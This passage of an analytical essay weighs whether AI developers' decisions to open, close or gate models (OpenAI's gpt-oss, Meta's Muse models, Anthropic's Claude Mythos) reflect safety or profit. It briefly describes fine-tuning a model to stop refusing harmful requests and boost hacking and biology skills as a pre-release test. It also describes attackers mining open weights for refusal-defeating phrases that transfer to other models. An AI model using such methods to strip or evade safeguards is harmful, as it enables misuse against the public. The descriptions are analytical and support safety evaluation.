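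A company with a long lead loses the least business by pausing, because its customers have no better alternative. A promise to pause only when it has such a lead is therefore weaker evidence of a safety motive than the promise Anthropic gave up. But a pause also achieves the most when nobody else is about to build an equally dangerous model, so a company sincerely concerned about safety might well choose the same condition.

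### Weighing several pieces of evidence

No single test is decisive, but we can combine them using Bayes' rule, based on how probable each observation would be under each motive. For an example with invented numbers, we can suppose that a company is driven by either profit or safety, and start with even odds.

The company first withholds a low-risk model. Suppose the probability of this is 0.95 if profit drives the company and 0.2 if safety does. Out of 1,000 companies of each kind, 950 profit-driven and 200 safety-driven ones would withhold such a model, so about 83 percent of those withholding it would be profit-driven. If the model had been dangerous, nearly all companies of both kinds would have withheld it, and the odds would have stayed about even.

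Then the company refuses paying customers whose requests look dangerous. Say this has a probability of 0.3 under the profit motive and 0.8 under the safety motive. Of the 950 profit-driven companies, 285 would refuse, as would 160 of the 200 safety-driven ones. The probability of a profit motive falls to 285 out of 445, or about 64 percent. In terms of odds, the calculation is

(0.95 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.8) ≈ 1.78 to 1.

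The result depends heavily on the inputs. A critic might say that profit-driven companies often refuse dangerous requests to avoid a scandal, and raise the probability that they refuse from 0.3 to 0.6. The probability of a profit motive is then 78 percent. The calculation also treats the two observations as independent once we know the motive. Counting five kinds of refusal separately would lower the probability of a profit motive to about 3 percent, but this would be a mistake if all five came from one decision to install a filter.

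Mixed motives cause a deeper problem. The 64 percent is the probability that the company is profit-driven, not the share of its motivation that came from profit. The example also leaves out companies like C in the table above, for which either motive would be enough. Suppose we add them as a third possibility and start with a third of the probability on each. Such a company would withhold the low-risk model for the revenue (0.95) and refuse the customers for safety (0.8). After the two observations, the probabilities are 63 percent for mixed motives, 24 percent for profit and 13 percent for safety.

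Those figures overstate the case for mixed motives, because a company that wants both money and safety may not refuse a customer when it would lose a sale. If we lower the probability of refusal from 0.8 to 0.55, mixed motives are still the most likely explanation, at 54 percent. An analyst who considers only a pure safety motive and a pure commercial one therefore excludes the most likely answer. People within a company also want different things. A safety team may have written the rule on refusals while the sales department decided to keep the old model closed.

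### Suspicious convergence

There is reason to be wary when a company says that its most profitable policy is also the safest. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines a man, Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his listener replies that they care more about human welfare, Oliver says that donating to the opera is best for that too.

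Lewis explains why this should make us suspicious. Even if two qualities tend to go together, the option that scores highest on one seldom scores highest on the other. Maximizing one usually means sacrificing some of the other, and when there are many good options, chance is likely to make a different one best on each quality. So bias is a more likely explanation of Oliver's claim than coincidence.

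As Lewis points out, it is less surprising for the most profitable option to also be the safest when there are few options. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has roughly two. But it could combine prices, contract terms, country bans and rules on stored data in thousands of ways, and it would be remarkable if the most profitable combination were also the safest in every detail. Rules that drive customers away, such as Anthropic's 30-day storage of business data, make a company's claims somewhat easier to believe.

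Lewis also sees a warning sign when a conclusion stays the same while the considerations behind it change. OpenAI's changing explanations for hiding its models' reasoning fit this pattern.

The opposite error is to reject a claim because the speaker profits from it. As Lewis says, Oliver could be biased and still be right. But if he is biased, his listener has reason to assume that he has chosen his evidence selectively, and to look for someone with less at stake. A developer may also know things about its model that nobody else does. To tell such knowledge from bias, Lewis suggests checking whether insiders have made better predictions than outsiders, and whether capable people tend to move towards the insiders' view.

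If a company says that its model can break into hospital networks, its income from keeping the model closed is a good reason to ask for a demonstration, but it isn't evidence of whether the demonstration would succeed. Anyone who dismisses the claim because of that income would also have to dismiss Nvidia's arguments for open weights, which are equally self-interested.

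## What do companies' decisions to open or close their models show?

In March 2024, OpenAI told the US government that "even our most capable current models are not rated as especially risky", but it kept their weights private. A model's danger and market value usually rise together, but in this case OpenAI rated the danger as low while the market value was high.

The rating came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company grades each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in fields such as hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI had also studied whether GPT-4 helped people create biological threats and found that it did not significantly add to the risk. If OpenAI had based its decision on the ratings alone, it could have published GPT-4.

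In the same comment, OpenAI repeated its 2020 argument that it can't predict every misuse in advance and needs to be able to respond. A careful company might therefore withhold a new model it rates as fairly safe, but this argument gets weaker the longer a model has been in use.

OpenAI followed that logic with GPT-2. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model once it had seen no significant misuse. By March 2024, customers had used GPT-3 for nearly four years, and OpenAI wrote that this had taught it about the misuse of such models. It had stopped selling the original GPT-3 models two months earlier but hadn't published them. This suggests a commercial motive, because OpenAI had built a business on GPT-3 and had never sold GPT-2. But GPT-3 was also much more capable, so the two models differed in risk.

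In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services, as part of a partnership formed the year before. The announcement doesn't say whether Microsoft received the weights. The deal shows that a large commercial partner could get terms that ordinary API customers couldn't. But a company worried about misuse might also make such a deal, because it can hold one known licensee to a contract. We would learn more from knowing whether OpenAI would have offered the same terms to a university with equally good security.

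OpenAI published other models in these years, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI listed brand, recruiting and attracting outside developers as reasons why companies open their models. Publishing a model can therefore be as commercial a decision as withholding it.

### The test before gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a permissive licence. Before the release, the company tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger model.

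OpenAI's researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise on security contests in which players break into a system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered model with other open and closed models.

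The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company rated below "high" in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models but did not advance the state of the art by much. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

This test is better evidence of a safety motive than a test of the unaltered model would have been, because it measures what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards. OpenAI had recommended such tests in its 2024 comment and followed its own advice when it had a model to release. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, covered only two fields, and used the training methods of 2025.

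The release also cost OpenAI little. GPT-5 came out two days later, so customers who wanted the best model still had to pay for it. In January, after the success of DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. By the time gpt-oss came out, competitors' free models had reduced both the marginal risk of publishing it and the revenue that OpenAI would lose. The case shows that OpenAI will publish a model that it has tested and that doesn't threaten its best products, but not whether it would publish a harmless model that earned a lot of money.

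### Meta's change of course

Meta used to be the standard example of a company that could release its models openly because it earned its money elsewhere. In July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business. Fortune (2025) quotes his claim that releasing the Llama models "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed providers. Meta still earns most of its money from advertising, but in 2026 it began keeping its best models closed.

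| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | How people could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta's own apps, with a private API preview for selected partners |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Meta's apps and its first paid API |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open | Download (a small model distilled from Muse Spark) |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed | Hosted only |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Download, or other companies' servers |

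Meta gave a safety reason for closing Muse Spark. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in June that the model had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks. In Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026), he says that Meta has many ways to reduce such risks in a product, but that this is "much harder" with an open model.

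The company's technical documents support him. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a version of the model that reasons for longer, could not rule out that the model would pose a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. Meta released that version in its own assistant because it judged the safeguards adequate, but anyone with the weights could have bypassed them.

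The commercial reasons are just as easy to find. Meta expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before, and The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* points out that such spending eventually has to pay for itself. By July, Meta was selling access to its models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Meta, once the open alternative to the closed laboratories, as their cheap competitor. Meta now charges developers one cent per generated image and offers paid plans for a programming tool.

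Meta closed Muse Spark three months before it opened the paid API, so API revenue can't have been the immediate reason, although Meta may already have been planning for it. At the time, the model mainly powered Meta's own assistant, an arrangement Fortune (2026) called even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta also had a reason to keep the technology from competitors, because its assistant competes with ChatGPT for users.

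Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, compared with 18 for its predecessor Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had published a year earlier. It also scored higher than GLM-5.1, an open model from Z.ai. Publishing Muse Spark in April would therefore certainly have given competitors something new, and might have done the same for attackers.

In August, Meta returned to open releases. It published Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes as Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time. In an essay published the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". Meta had now cited safety both for closing a model and for opening one. The two arguments are compatible, since one concerns misuse and the other the concentration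 of power, but a company that can choose between them can defend almost any release on safety grounds. Nolan also suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and win political support.

Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would be released within weeks. Two months later, Meta published Muse Spark Open, which *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes as probably version 1.2 with additional safety training. By then it was no longer Meta's best model, because Muse Wonder had come out three days earlier. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Wang as saying at the time that Meta would usually keep its strongest models closed because of "both safety and capabilities". "Capabilities" could refer to what makes a model dangerous or to what makes it valuable.

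Safety could explain the delay, since the extra training and tests took time. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that the model passed release criteria Meta derived from its safety framework. Commercial interest could also explain the delay, since Meta gave up less by waiting until it had something better to sell.

Meta couldn't rule out that the June version of Muse Spark posed a high biological risk without safeguards, yet in October it published what appears to be an improved version. Later tests may have reassured the company. It may also have judged that the release added little risk, since anyone could already download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Lambert places ahead of Muse Spark Open. Either would be a good reason to publish. The extra safety training would be a weaker reason, because users can undo it with further training. To know whether the release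 was safe, outsiders would need the results of a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

The timing also suited Meta's business. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even when the Chinese models come out first. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one, by his count. Meta could therefore win many users with a model that no longer led the field.

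European law may have influenced the decision too. The EU's AI Act excuses developers of free and open models from some paperwork, but Constantin notes that the exemption ends once a model poses a "systemic risk", so a company can benefit only by opening a weaker model. But Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify as free and open, because its licence restricts what people may do with the model and requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to get a separate agreement to use it in their products. If Meta had mainly wanted the exemption, it would probably have chosen a simpler licence.

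Meta's history shows that a company with advertising revenue won't always publish its models. It doesn't show how much safety concerns contributed to the change, because Meta's models became more capable, its spending nearly doubled, and its rivals and legal duties changed at about the same time.

### Companies that open their strongest models

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have gone further than Meta by publishing their best or near-best models. These models are not obviously safer than those that American companies withhold. The safeguards of DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 barely hindered government testers, and GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox. If companies considered only danger when deciding what to publish, they would have kept these models closed.

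The need to earn money from AI doesn't determine whether a company publishes its models either. Moonshot and Z.ai depend on selling AI services, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but still publish their model weights. Their market position is a better explanation. A company that trails the leaders gives up less by publishing, since customers who will pay for the best model can buy a better one elsewhere. Many foreign customers also don't want to send their data to China, so open weights let them run a Chinese model on their own servers. These companies also answer to a different government, so we can't attribute the contrast with American laboratories to the market alone.

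Lambert reports that some open developers, as Meta does, require large companies to sign a separate licence so that the developers can claim a share of what hosts earn from selling their published models. In the earlier example, a host spent $2 to produce a million tokens. If the developer took 20 percent of sales, the host would have to charge at least $2.50 to cover its costs, and the developer would earn 50 cents or more without running a server. Such a licence protects part of the revenue that secrecy protects, while still letting customers run and study the model. It does not stop criminals, who ignore licences, and Lambert expects many businesses to ignore them too.

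Alibaba is closer to Meta. It has a large cloud business, and Xu and colleagues point out that it charges customers to run its open Qwen models there. Developers have published more than 150,000 modified versions of these models, and anyone who needs servers to run one is a potential cloud customer. Even so, in September 2025 Alibaba introduced Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, only as a hosted service.

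The French company Mistral has alternated between closing and opening its models. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in May 2025 and published the weights of the larger Mistral Large 3 that December. When it announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, the weights were not yet available. If Mistral withheld models because of their danger, it would be unlikely to close the medium one and open the large one half a year later, unless the danger had fallen in the meantime. The marginal risk may have fallen, because stronger open models appeared in those months. But those models also made it harder for Mistral to charge for exclusive access.

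Elon Musk sued OpenAI for becoming closed, and a few weeks later, in March 2024, his own company, xAI, published the weights of Grok-1. It then launched Grok 2, Grok 3 and Grok 4 as hosted models. Musk had made openness a matter of principle, but he made the same choice as OpenAI once he had competitive models to sell. That doesn't prove his motive was commercial, since these models could also do more harm than Grok-1.

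### Retired flagships

In August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2, a year after launching it and after two newer generations had replaced it. We would expect this from a company that withholds a model only while it is unusually dangerous or valuable. But the licence forbade using Grok 2 to train other AI models, so xAI protected itself against competitors even with a model it no longer needed.

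There is no public record of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google doing the same with their former flagship language models, such as GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 2 or the first Gemini Ultra. Google publishes a separate family of open models, Gemma, and OpenAI built gpt-oss as a new model instead of opening an old one.

The misuse argument for keeping GPT-3 closed is now very weak, because anyone can download gpt-oss, a more capable model, from OpenAI itself. The direct commercial argument is weak too, because hardly anyone would pay for GPT-3 when better models are free. Safety concerns give a company a reason to withhold dangerous models, but neither safety nor profit gives it a particular reason to publish harmless ones that no longer sell. Old models may stay closed because nobody at the company gains much by opening them.

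Another innocent explanation for withholding weights is legal exposure. Language models can memorise passages from their training data, and authors and publishers who had the weights could search for their own work without a hosted service's filters. This risk doesn't rule out a release, since Meta published Llama models while authors were suing it over training data, but a company with less to gain might decide differently.

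Trade secrets are a better explanation for withholding some models than others. GPT-4's weights would reveal its size and structure, which OpenAI has never disclosed and may have reused in later models. OpenAI described GPT-3's design in a 2020 paper and gave its size, 175 billion parameters, in the announcement of the Microsoft licence, so competitors would learn much less from its weights.

Supporting an open model well can be expensive. Meta made Muse Spark Open work with at least six programs for running models and tuned it for chips from several manufacturers. A company could avoid most of this work by putting an old model online without promising to maintain it. It would still need to test what a malicious user could do with the model, but OpenAI argued in 2024 that for a very expensive model, this testing costs at most a small fraction of development.

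People can also use a retired model to attack its successors. An attacker who has the weights can search systematically for phrases that defeat the model's refusals, and these phrases sometimes work on other models too. This is a safety reason to keep a recent model closed even after open models have overtaken it. It applies much less to the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse requests the way later models do.

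## Why did Anthropic restrict Claude Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it withheld the weights and also refused to sell most customers hosted access. This is a gated release, in which only customers approved by the developer or a government get access. A gated release should be better evidence of the company's motive than withheld weights are, because the company loses sales, at least for a while.

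### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that the model's hacking ability came from general improvements, not special training. A model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find its flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

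Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start. Eleven partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover the partners' use. It also promised $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic, for the first time, published a model card, 244 pages long, without putting the model on sale, and announced no plans to sell it later.

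On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which was sensible because every partner gives thieves another way to steal the model.

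A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards (ForkLog, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 percent less than Mythos Preview. According to Willison (2026), both models were offline from 12 June to 1 July because of a US government order.

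Anthropic still restricted access in November, when the newest version was Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model is available only to security teams and life scientists who pass a verification process, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies from a safety perspective, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought showed it simply wanted to win the race to superintelligence. In October, Dario Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them was holding Mythos back for four months. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, says that Anthropic had a trained model of this class by February and kept it from the public until the safeguards were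 ready in June. Outsiders could see the delay from April to June for themselves. Anthropic had not previously disclosed the delay from February to April, and we have only Amodei's word for it, which he gave while defending his company.

### Four explanations

Anthropic says it restricted access to Claude Mythos because the model is a danger to software security. Sceptics have suggested that the company had too few processors to serve everyone, that it wanted to protect the model from rivals and sell it to large businesses, or that it wanted publicity. Each explanation leads to predictions about who would get access and when access would widen.

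| Explanation | Who gets access first | When access widens |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to software security | Organisations that can repair important software | When safeguards can block attacks; the hacking skills stay gated |
| Too little computing capacity | Customers who pay the most or use the least | When processors arrive or the model gets cheaper to run |
| Protection from rivals and support for enterprise sales | Large customers under contract, but not rival developers | Late, perhaps once a better model is ready for the large customers |
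| Publicity | Famous companies | When attention has peaked and there is something to sell |

The list of launch partners is weak evidence either way, because Apple and Microsoft maintain important software but can also pay well, sign contracts and impress investors. The June expansion, which added suppliers of power, water and healthcare and nonprofits that maintain widely used code, is more informative. A water company is unlikely to impress investors or buy very many tokens, so its inclusion fits the security explanation best.

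### The flaws that Mythos found

The security explanation depends on Mythos being able to do what Anthropic claimed. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but this is its own count. It also said that people could not verify, disclose and repair flaws as fast as such models found them, so outsiders had probably not checked many of the reported flaws.

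The best evidence that Mythos finds real flaws comes from those that the software's own maintainers accepted and repaired. In FreeBSD, an operating system on which Sony's PlayStation is built, Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw that allowed an attacker to run code on someone else's machine over a network. It also wrote a working attack. FreeBSD has repaired the flaw, which is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-4747. OpenBSD, a related system known for its security, repaired a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos had found. Experts had been reading this code for decades, and the volunteers who maintain it had no reason to flatter Anthropic. However, a few confirmed cases don't show that the thousands of others are real.

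AISI independently measured a jump in Mythos Preview's hacking ability. This evidence is more general, although AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

### What AISLE reproduced

The security firm AISLE soon argued that much cheaper models could do similar work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes how AISLE isolated the code relevant to the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small open-weight models. He reports that they "recovered much of the same analysis".

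All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, according to a passage quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. One of them uses 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, less than 0.5% of the lower of the two Mythos prices.

Results on the OpenBSD flaw varied much more. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole attack in one run and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios". In a separate replication by the security firm Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

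AISLE's models had an easier task than Mythos because AISLE gave them the vulnerable function directly, often with a hint such as "consider wraparound behavior". An operating system has millions of lines of code, and finding the few vulnerable ones is a large part of the work. AISLE acknowledges this difference in its post, and readers focused on it when evelinag (2026) shared the post on the forum Hacker News.

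False alarms make the difference even bigger. A commenter in a discussion of *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that AISLE's models had flagged all 18 cases that had a flaw, but also 12 of the 18 that didn't. A model with this record looks excellent when it's given a single function. But in a program with 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, it would flag the flawed function along with about 6,666 sound ones, and someone would have to check them all.

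Fort answers that good software around a model can do the narrowing down. AISLE has a full system of this kind, and in an exchange under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* he objects to people confusing it with his "toy experiments with tiny models". The evidence for the full system is better. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort writes that AISLE examined FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished and found three more flaws, which FreeBSD's security team confirmed.

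AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* argues that the biggest models are not the best choice for security work. AISLE has an interest in this conclusion because it has a specialised system of its own. But the three FreeBSD flaws are real, and they show that an expert team could find some of what Mythos had missed.

AISLE's results weaken the case for keeping Mythos from the most capable attackers, who are also the hardest to stop by other means. A skilled group that can build a system like AISLE's would gain less from Mythos than Anthropic's announcement suggested. The case for keeping Mythos from everyone else is mostly intact. A group without that expertise would gain much more, because Mythos can search the code and write the attack with little human help.

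### The week between two announcements

The timing of the June release casts some doubt on the security explanation. On 2 June, seven days before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that selling Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, and that it had not yet created them and knew of no other developer that had.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus mocked the change in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, writing that Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door" just as businesses were starting to limit their spending on AI. He also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement.

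One possible explanation comes from the 2 June post, in which Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. Strong safeguards are much easier to build if they don't have to be precise, because the developer can block nearly everything that looks like hacking, including many honest users' requests. Fable 5's broad refusals at launch fit this approach, so Anthropic may have decided to release crude safeguards while it worked on better ones. But the company must have known on 2 June what it was about to release, and its post that day would not have led readers to expect a public version within a week.

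The release of Fable 5 also comes close to one of the experiments that nobody can run on a real company, removing the danger to see whether the restriction stays. Anthropic blocked most of the model's dangerous uses and immediately sold access to anyone who would pay. If it had mainly wanted to keep its best programming model for large customers, it would have had no reason to do this in June. The experiment is imperfect because other things had changed since April, including Anthropic's supply of processors. It also doesn't show why Anthropic kept the weights private throughout.

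The remaining restrictions also fit the security explanation, because Anthropic limits advanced hacking abilities wherever they occur, not only in its Mythos models. Verified security teams can apply to use these abilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which anyone can use for other work. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6 percent on a set of simulated attacks, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1.

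### Too few processors?

A company that can't serve everyone has a good reason to restrict access to its most demanding model, and safety is a more flattering explanation than a shortage. Anthropic was growing very fast in the spring. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reports that the company's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, more than three times the figure at the end of 2025. Anthropic had also just agreed with Google and Broadcom on several gigawatts of computing capacity, and Calvin's list in October included a $500 billion computing deal.

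These deals show that Anthropic expected to need far more processors, as any company growing at that rate would. They don't show that it lacked the processors to sell Mythos in April. The April agreement also can't explain a release in June, because new data centres take too long to build.

There are a few more direct hints of a shortage. *Anthropic Mythos*, an anonymous collection of notes and so a weak source, says that subscribers could use Fable 5 within their plans only until 22 June and then had to buy credits because capacity was limited. A forum commenter on *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* speculates that early 2026 hardware was still slightly inefficient at running the very largest models and would improve by the end of the year. The fall in price from $25 to $8 per million input tokens is consistent with Mythos models becoming cheaper to run, although competition could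 also explain it.

The free credits are weak evidence against a shortage of processors, because Anthropic could easily have offered them during one. At the April price, $100 million in credits buys only 800 billion tokens of output, less than 1 percent of the traffic that passed through OpenRouter in a year.

A shortage of capacity also doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos according to what customers wanted it for. Anthropic could have rationed the model by raising the price or limiting each customer's use. Nor can it save much capacity by refusing hacking questions on Opus 5.5 while answering every other kind. Limited capacity may have delayed the public release or kept the price high, but it doesn't explain the restrictions still in force in November.

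### Rivals and large customers

The software engineer David Crawshaw called the safety explanation "marketing cover". Restricting access might have served two commercial interests. It makes distillation harder, because Anthropic knows each customer and a laboratory can't open thousands of fake accounts. It also gives large businesses a reason to sign contracts with Anthropic, if doing so gets them the best model before their smaller competitors.

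Amodei said distillation was not a serious commercial threat, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian news report. He said his concern was that another system could acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's complaint in February that competitors were copying its work cheaply. A company can exaggerate a commercial threat to get policymakers to act, or play it down when critics accuse it of greed, and it is hard to tell which Anthropic did here.

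The release of Fable 5 is better evidence. Anyone has been able to pay for it since June, and it has the programming skills that distillers wanted most. If Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly to prevent copying, it gave up much of that protection after two months. Anthropic did add technical defences against distillation and limit Fable 5's help with AI research, so protection from rivals clearly influenced the terms of the release. But Google, which makes the competing Gemini models, had access to Mythos from the first day, though it may have been an exception because it also sells Claude through its cloud.

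The evidence on enterprise sales is mixed. Through Glasswing, Anthropic began working closely with about 200 organisations, many of them customers that any AI company would want. It also launched Claude Security, a commercial product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. By November it ran on Mythos 5.2, the gated model.

On the other hand, Anthropic cut its price by 68 percent while still restricting access, which a company using scarcity to charge more would not do. In November, verified customers paid less for Mythos 5.2 than the public had paid for Fable 5 in June. Anthropic may instead have profited from long contracts and loyal customers, but it has not published the terms of those contracts.

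### "Fear-based marketing"

On the podcast *Core Memory* in April, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He compared the company to someone who says they have built a bomb and are about to drop it on you, then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, but only if they pick you as a customer.

Altman's fuller remarks, which HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* relays from Business Insider, are less dismissive. He said some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and some of the justifications for this were real because there would be legitimate safety concerns. But he objected that fear is probably the most effective way to justify control by people who think only they can be trusted. He also expected some very dangerous models to need a different kind of release, although OpenAI would lean towards broad access.

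Altman was talking about his closest competitor, and Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* replies that he has used the same rhetoric. He has signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI and told Congress that the technology needed regulation. He could still be right about Anthropic, even though he is being inconsistent.

Anthropic did benefit from the attention. In June, a CNBC article that Low (2026) reposted described Fable 5 as a potential new source of income ahead of a very large stock market listing. One commentator in the article thought Anthropic had been right to take Mythos seriously, but also called it "clever marketing" to tell people that a product is too strong for them to have. The restriction can be both a sincere precaution and good marketing, which fits the evidence better than Altman's reading does. A pure publicity stunt wouldn't need real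 flaws in FreeBSD, a verification programme or restrictions that still excluded customers seven months later.

The public warning served defenders as well as Anthropic, because companies outside the project needed to know that they should repair their software faster. Anthropic could have sought less attention, for instance by approaching software makers privately, but a secret shared with more than 50 organisations would probably have leaked.

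We have to weigh the benefits of publicity against the sales that Anthropic gave up. Two days after the announcement, Romero (2026) argued in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* that a company giving up so much revenue must have a good reason. He wrote that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it didn't know what the model could do, whereas Anthropic was holding back Mythos because it did know.

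It is unclear how much money Anthropic gave up, because caution may be profitable. On 30 November, shortly after its stock market listing, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, he said the delay was a precaution and not a response to any incident, and the company moved dozens of employees from developing models to security and monitoring. Its shares were up 8 percent that day.

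Shares rise for many reasons, so we can't infer from one day's trading what investors thought of the delay. But if investors do reward caution, a delay is a less costly signal than it looks. The same would apply to Mythos, which Anthropic held back in the months before it sold shares to the public.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

Five months after Altman's interview, OpenAI restricted one of its own models for similar reasons. It concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full hacking abilities. The version OpenAI sells to the public refuses advanced hacking requests.

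This resembles the division between Fable and Mythos, though OpenAI released a public version much faster than Anthropic had in the spring. Altman had publicly ridiculed Anthropic's restriction, so adopting a similar one was embarrassing. That is modest evidence that people at both companies believed the danger was real, though a cynic could say that OpenAI copied a tactic it had seen work well.

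### Which explanations can be true together

Anthropic could have feared attacks, been short of processors, wanted to slow its rivals and welcomed the publicity all at once, and nothing in the record rules out any of these explanations. But only the danger to software security explains both why Anthropic chose water and power companies as partners and why it still limits hacking in models that are otherwise on general sale. A shortage of processors could explain part of the wait between February and June. Commercial rivalry probably shaped the defences against copying, and the hope of publicity may have shaped how Anthropic told the story.

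We can't tell from the public record whether Anthropic would have waited four months for safety reasons alone. We would need to know how many processors it had free in the spring, when the Fable safeguards first passed its tests, and how much its managers expected to lose by waiting, none of which Anthropic has published.

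## How do open-weight advocates and safety researchers read the overlap?

In July 2026, the suspicion that Anthropic was using safety as a cover for profit spread from Mythos to the company's views on open-weight models. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation.

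On 24 July, a group led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. The newsletter AI Central counted more than 270 within two weeks. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic never signed. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model.

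In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He proposed instead keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### Competition and lock-in

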